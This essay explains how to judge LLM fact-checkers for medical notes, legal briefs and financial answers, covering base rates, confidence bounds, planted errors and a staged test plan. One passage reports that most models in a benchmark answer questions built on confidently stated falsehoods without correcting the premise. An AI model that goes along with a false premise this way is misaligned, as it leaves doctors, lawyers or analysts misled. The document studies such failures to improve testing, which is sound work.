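A rate also depends on its denominator. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from 25 PriMock57 transcripts under 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

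The 1.47% looks far better than 31.3%, but the notes averaged 29 sentences. If the errors fell independently, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{29}\approx 35\%.$$

The true share is at most 42%, since 191 sentences can affect no more than 191 of the 450 notes, and it would be below 35% if errors clustered. The similarity to 31.3% is a coincidence. Asgari and colleagues' figure counts minor hallucinations but not omissions, while the scribe audit counts omissions and filters out most minor errors.

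The doctors found that the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences. That is almost four omissions per note, and nine times the number of hallucinations. The omission rate is even easier to misread, because at 3.45% it is only about twice the hallucination rate. The percentage is low because a transcript has many more sentences than a note, and few of them need recording.

Every author lists Tortus AI, a scribe company, as an affiliation. The overall rates also combine results from good and bad set-ups. One set-up produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes and another produced one, so the 1.47% isn't the rate for any particular product.

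### When most flags are false

A checker's usefulness depends on how common errors are in the text it checks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong claims and clears 95% of the correct ones. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong claims, but also 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are for claims that are wrong.

In general, if a share $w$ of claims is wrong, and the checker flags a share $s$ of the wrong claims and $f$ of the sound ones, the share of flags that are right is

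$$\frac{ws}{ws+(1-w)f}.$$

The same checker would look much better on a test set with more errors:

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Many benchmarks resemble the first row because researchers want enough errors to measure. A hospital's summaries are probably closer to the last row. With 30 claims per summary, the checker would raise at least one false alarm on about 79% of error-free summaries ($1-0.95^{30}$, if false alarms are independent).

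Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. In the last row, the checker gives the right verdict on 949 of 1,000 claims, or 94.9%. A program that passes every claim would score 98% but catch no errors. Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching the last few errors. If the checker flagged only 1% of sound claims, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and 18 of its 28 flags would be right.

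### What zero errors in a test proves

A supplier may report that its checker accepted none of 92 wrong claims. The bound for a run of accepted claims without errors also applies here, with the wrong claims as the sample. If the claims are independent, the true false-accept rate is below $1-0.05^{1/92}\approx 3.2\%$ with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of wrong claims tested. A checker that accepts one wrong claim in 100 would still accept none of the 92 about 40% of the time.

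Even at a rate of 3.2%, a hospital that checks a million claims a year, 20,000 of them wrong, could let through up to 640 wrong claims. A single false accept among the 92 would raise the upper limit to about 5%. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. VeriFin accepted none of the ten wrong answers from GPT-5.5 on FinanceBench, but its true rate of false accepts could still be as high as 26%.

The limit applies only if the 92 claims are representative of the errors that will occur in use. If the supplier made all of them by swapping one year's figure for another's, the result doesn't show whether the checker catches wrong signs or misread footnotes. If they came from five documents, the checker may have succeeded 92 times for the same few reasons, and the real limit is higher.

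### Clean accounts that models flag

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) shows how much can go wrong in building a test. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if the figures in a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement conflict. Panda took the figures from the tagged filings of 43 large US companies. Each company has one clean set of statements and up to 46 altered copies, each with one changed figure, for a total of 1,985 sets.

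In 119 of the altered copies, the changed figure was in a line that the model never received, so a checker could find the error only by guessing. If the test had kept these copies, a perfect checker would have caught only 94% of the errors, while a program that flagged everything would have caught 100%. Panda relabelled these copies "not enough information" and left them out of the scores.

Panda used 105 sets, 43 clean and 62 with an error, to test 14 language models and a program that applies 15 fixed accounting rules.

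| Checker | Errors caught | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

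Seven models flagged every set they were given, so their verdicts carried no information. They still got an F1 score of 74.3%, higher than the fixed rules (68.1%) or Gemma (60.8%). A buyer who compared checkers by F1 or by errors caught would have picked one of these seven models over the rules.

Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real gaps between figures that had a harmless explanation, not arithmetic mistakes. In Cisco's clean statements, for example, the model added cash, receivables and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and reported a conflict with total current assets of 35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the simplified statement left out the other current assets that make up the difference.

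The instruction probably contributed, because its checklist of simplified sums may have suggested to the models that the visible lines should always add up. Panda wrote a version that warns models about missing lines but hasn't compared the 14 models on it. The table therefore shows results under only one instruction, and a better one might improve some models' results.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates its accuracy. Panda's program had changed some figures to values such as 534.66 million in statements that otherwise used whole millions, and the decimals made the errors easy to spot. With the altered figures rounded, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors and still flagged no clean statements. However, the test included only 43 clean sets, and Panda puts the upper limit for the true false-alarm rate at 8.2%.

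### Planted and natural errors

Researchers test checkers on planted errors because natural ones take experts a long time to find. If 2% of claims are wrong, experts have to label about 4,600 claims to find 92 errors, which would take about 190 hours at the pace of the clinicians who labelled VeriFact's data. Testers already know where the planted errors are, so they can count every one the checker misses.

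Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. They were easier to catch in FinVerBench because of the decimals, and in LePhantomCite because of the nonexistent reporter series. Panda points out that real misstatements in company accounts often involve several coordinated changes that keep the totals consistent, whereas FinVerBench changes one figure at random.

A planted test also contains only the kinds of error its designers thought of. In one consultation from the scribe audit, a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a brace for the arm. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. Fox and colleagues couldn't fit this error into any of their categories, which they had based on published schemes, so a tester working from those categories would probably not have planted it.

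Difficult test material is also hard to invent. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations with details that scribes tend to get wrong, and 18.3% of the resulting notes had an upheld error, compared with 43.4% of notes from the recorded consultations in PriMock57. A good test needs planted errors to measure how many the checker misses, and natural drafts to show which errors occur and how often.

### When experts disagree

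Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. *One note in three* cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bergman's group also evaluated an AI scribe from the company that employs all of that study's authors. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that doctors don't mind.

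Clinical inference causes much of the disagreement. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, give the example of a patient with burning stomach pain who has taken ibuprofen daily without food for six months. The doctor never mentions an ulcer, but the note lists it as a working diagnosis. An LLM judge instructed to flag everything not explicitly stated found a hallucination rate of 35.2% in notes from 100 consultations. When the researchers allowed reasonable medical inferences and gave the judge a medical knowledge base, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

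Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, and their preferred standard makes such software look better. They also changed two things at once, so the effect of each is unclear. Two reviewers can also flag the same share of claims but disagree on which ones. Still, the ulcer example is a fair objection to the literal standard. The tester has to decide beforehand whether such a diagnosis is an error, acceptable, or acceptable only if labeled as inferred.

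### Related models and remembered answers

A checker may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors. Both will miss the same error about 1% of the time if their misses are unrelated, but the figure could be close to 10% if they are versions of the same model.

In the scribe audit, Claude Opus 5 both proposed errors and reviewed them. It rejected 90.6% of its own proposals, while GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3% of them, so it wasn't lenient with its own work. The greater danger is that GPT-5.5 never reviewed the errors Claude Opus 5 missed. Fox and colleagues didn't measure how many there were, and nobody reviewed the 7,780 possible errors that Claude Opus 5 discarded as unimportant. To test for shared blind spots, a hospital can compare how many natural errors the checker misses in drafts by its own model family and in drafts by an unrelated one.

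A test can also mislead because of contamination, which means that the test material or the answers were in the model's training data. Company filings are public, so a model that remembers the real figure could spot an altered one without comparing the statements, but its memory wouldn't help it check next year's accounts. PriMock57 and ACI-Bench have been public since 2022 and 2023, so scribes and checkers may have trained on them too. Panda suggests testing on invented companies or on filings from after the model's training ended.

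### Misleading questions

An error can also start in the question. Apple's operating expenses rose in fiscal 2025, but an analyst might ask why they fell. A model might answer with accurate statements about cost control and never correct the premise. A checker that looks only at the claims in the answer could pass all of them.

In AdversaRiskQA, Szelestey and colleagues tested six models on 200 health, 100 finance and 100 law questions that each begin with a confidently stated falsehood. A response counted as correct if it would make a reader realise that the premise was false. One question starts, "As we know, police may demand identification from anyone at any time without reason", and then asks who authorises a search warrant. Five of the six models answered without correcting the claim about identification.

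GPT-5 did this for an average of 90.2% of questions, and Qwen3-Next-80B for 73.3%. After the researchers removed questions that had produced empty or garbled responses, Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher, with 94.7% to GPT-5's 91.4%. The filtered score may be a better measure of what a model knows, but a doctor who gets an empty response still has no answer. A test should therefore report failed responses separately rather than drop them.

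GPT-5-mini, which marked the responses in this test, also made mistakes. People agreed with it on 90% to 95% of a sample, and an error rate of 5% to 10% is too high to separate two models that are three points apart. GPT-5 had also helped to write the questions it was later tested on. The benchmark measures whether models know that a premise is false, so it tests truth rather than factual consistency, but a tester can easily write similar questions about a particular record.

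### A test plan

A hospital, law firm or bank can test a checker on its own documents before relying on it. The table gives a starting point for each.

| | Hospital | Law firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The patient's record as it stood when the model wrote the draft | The full cited opinions and a citator | The filing, including its tagged figures |
| Units to count | Claims and whole summaries | Citations and whole briefs | Figures and whole answers |
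| Severe error | A wrong dose | A misstated holding | A figure from the wrong year |
| Severe omission | A drug allergy | An exception to the court's rule | The expected loss of a major customer |
| Misleading question | "She takes 5 mg of warfarin, so when is her next blood test?" when the dose is 2.5 mg | "How does *Casey* apply here?" after *Dobbs* | "Why did expenses fall?" when they rose |

The first step is to write rules that state how much outside knowledge the checker may use, whether it should accept inferences and rounded figures, and what makes an error severe. Severity needs examples as well as definitions. In the scribe audit, the two clinicians used the same written scale, but when they disagreed with the models' grades, one always chose a more severe grade and the other always chose a less severe one.

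The next step uses about 100 recent, unedited drafts. Two experts independently compare each draft with its source, looking for wrong claims and omissions, without seeing the checker's verdicts. A third expert settles disagreements. This shows how common each kind of natural error is and how many the checker misses. If the drafts are summaries of 30 claims, each of the two experts would need about 125 hours at the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, so a smaller organisation may have to use fewer drafts and accept wider margins of error. Even the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

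The experts then correct the drafts, and the clean texts are used to measure false alarms. If the checker flags none of 100 clean texts, its true false-alarm rate per text is probably below 3%. Making three altered copies of each clean text, with one severe error in each, gives 300 planted errors. These should have the same mix of types as the natural errors the experts found, and the same formatting and rounding as real text. If the checker misses none of the 300, its false-accept rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%, though that limit may be somewhat higher because the copies come from the same 100 drafts.

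A checker can be good at catching wrong claims and still miss nearly every omission, so the tester makes a separate set of copies for omissions and reports those results separately. Each copy has one important fact removed everywhere it appears. The tester also includes a few misleading questions and adds a few false flags to those that experts review. The false flags show whether the experts are judging the evidence or just agreeing with the checker.

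The results should include the exact model, instruction and settings, the number of abstentions and failed responses, and the share of flags that would be right at the natural error rate. An update can change these results. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of Panda's clean statements, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. Suppliers don't always make updates visible. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes. A contract should therefore require notice of changes, and the buyer should rerun a small fixed set of clean and altered texts every week. After any announced change, the buyer should repeat the full test and include some cases the supplier has never seen.

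The last stage tests the checker together with the people who use it. Reviewers work at their normal speed on drafts from closed cases, with errors planted in them. A random half of the drafts include the checker's flags. The tester counts the errors that remain when reviewers sign the drafts, the correct statements they wrongly change, and the minutes they spend. About 50 errors in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of errors caught from a third to 60%, though more are needed if only a few reviewers take part.

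A checker that catches most errors can still do poorly in this trial. In the example with 67 flags, the checker catches 18 of 20 errors. If reviewers get used to false alarms and dismiss half of the correct flags, they act on only nine. They may also read the unflagged text less carefully and miss errors that they would have caught without the checker.
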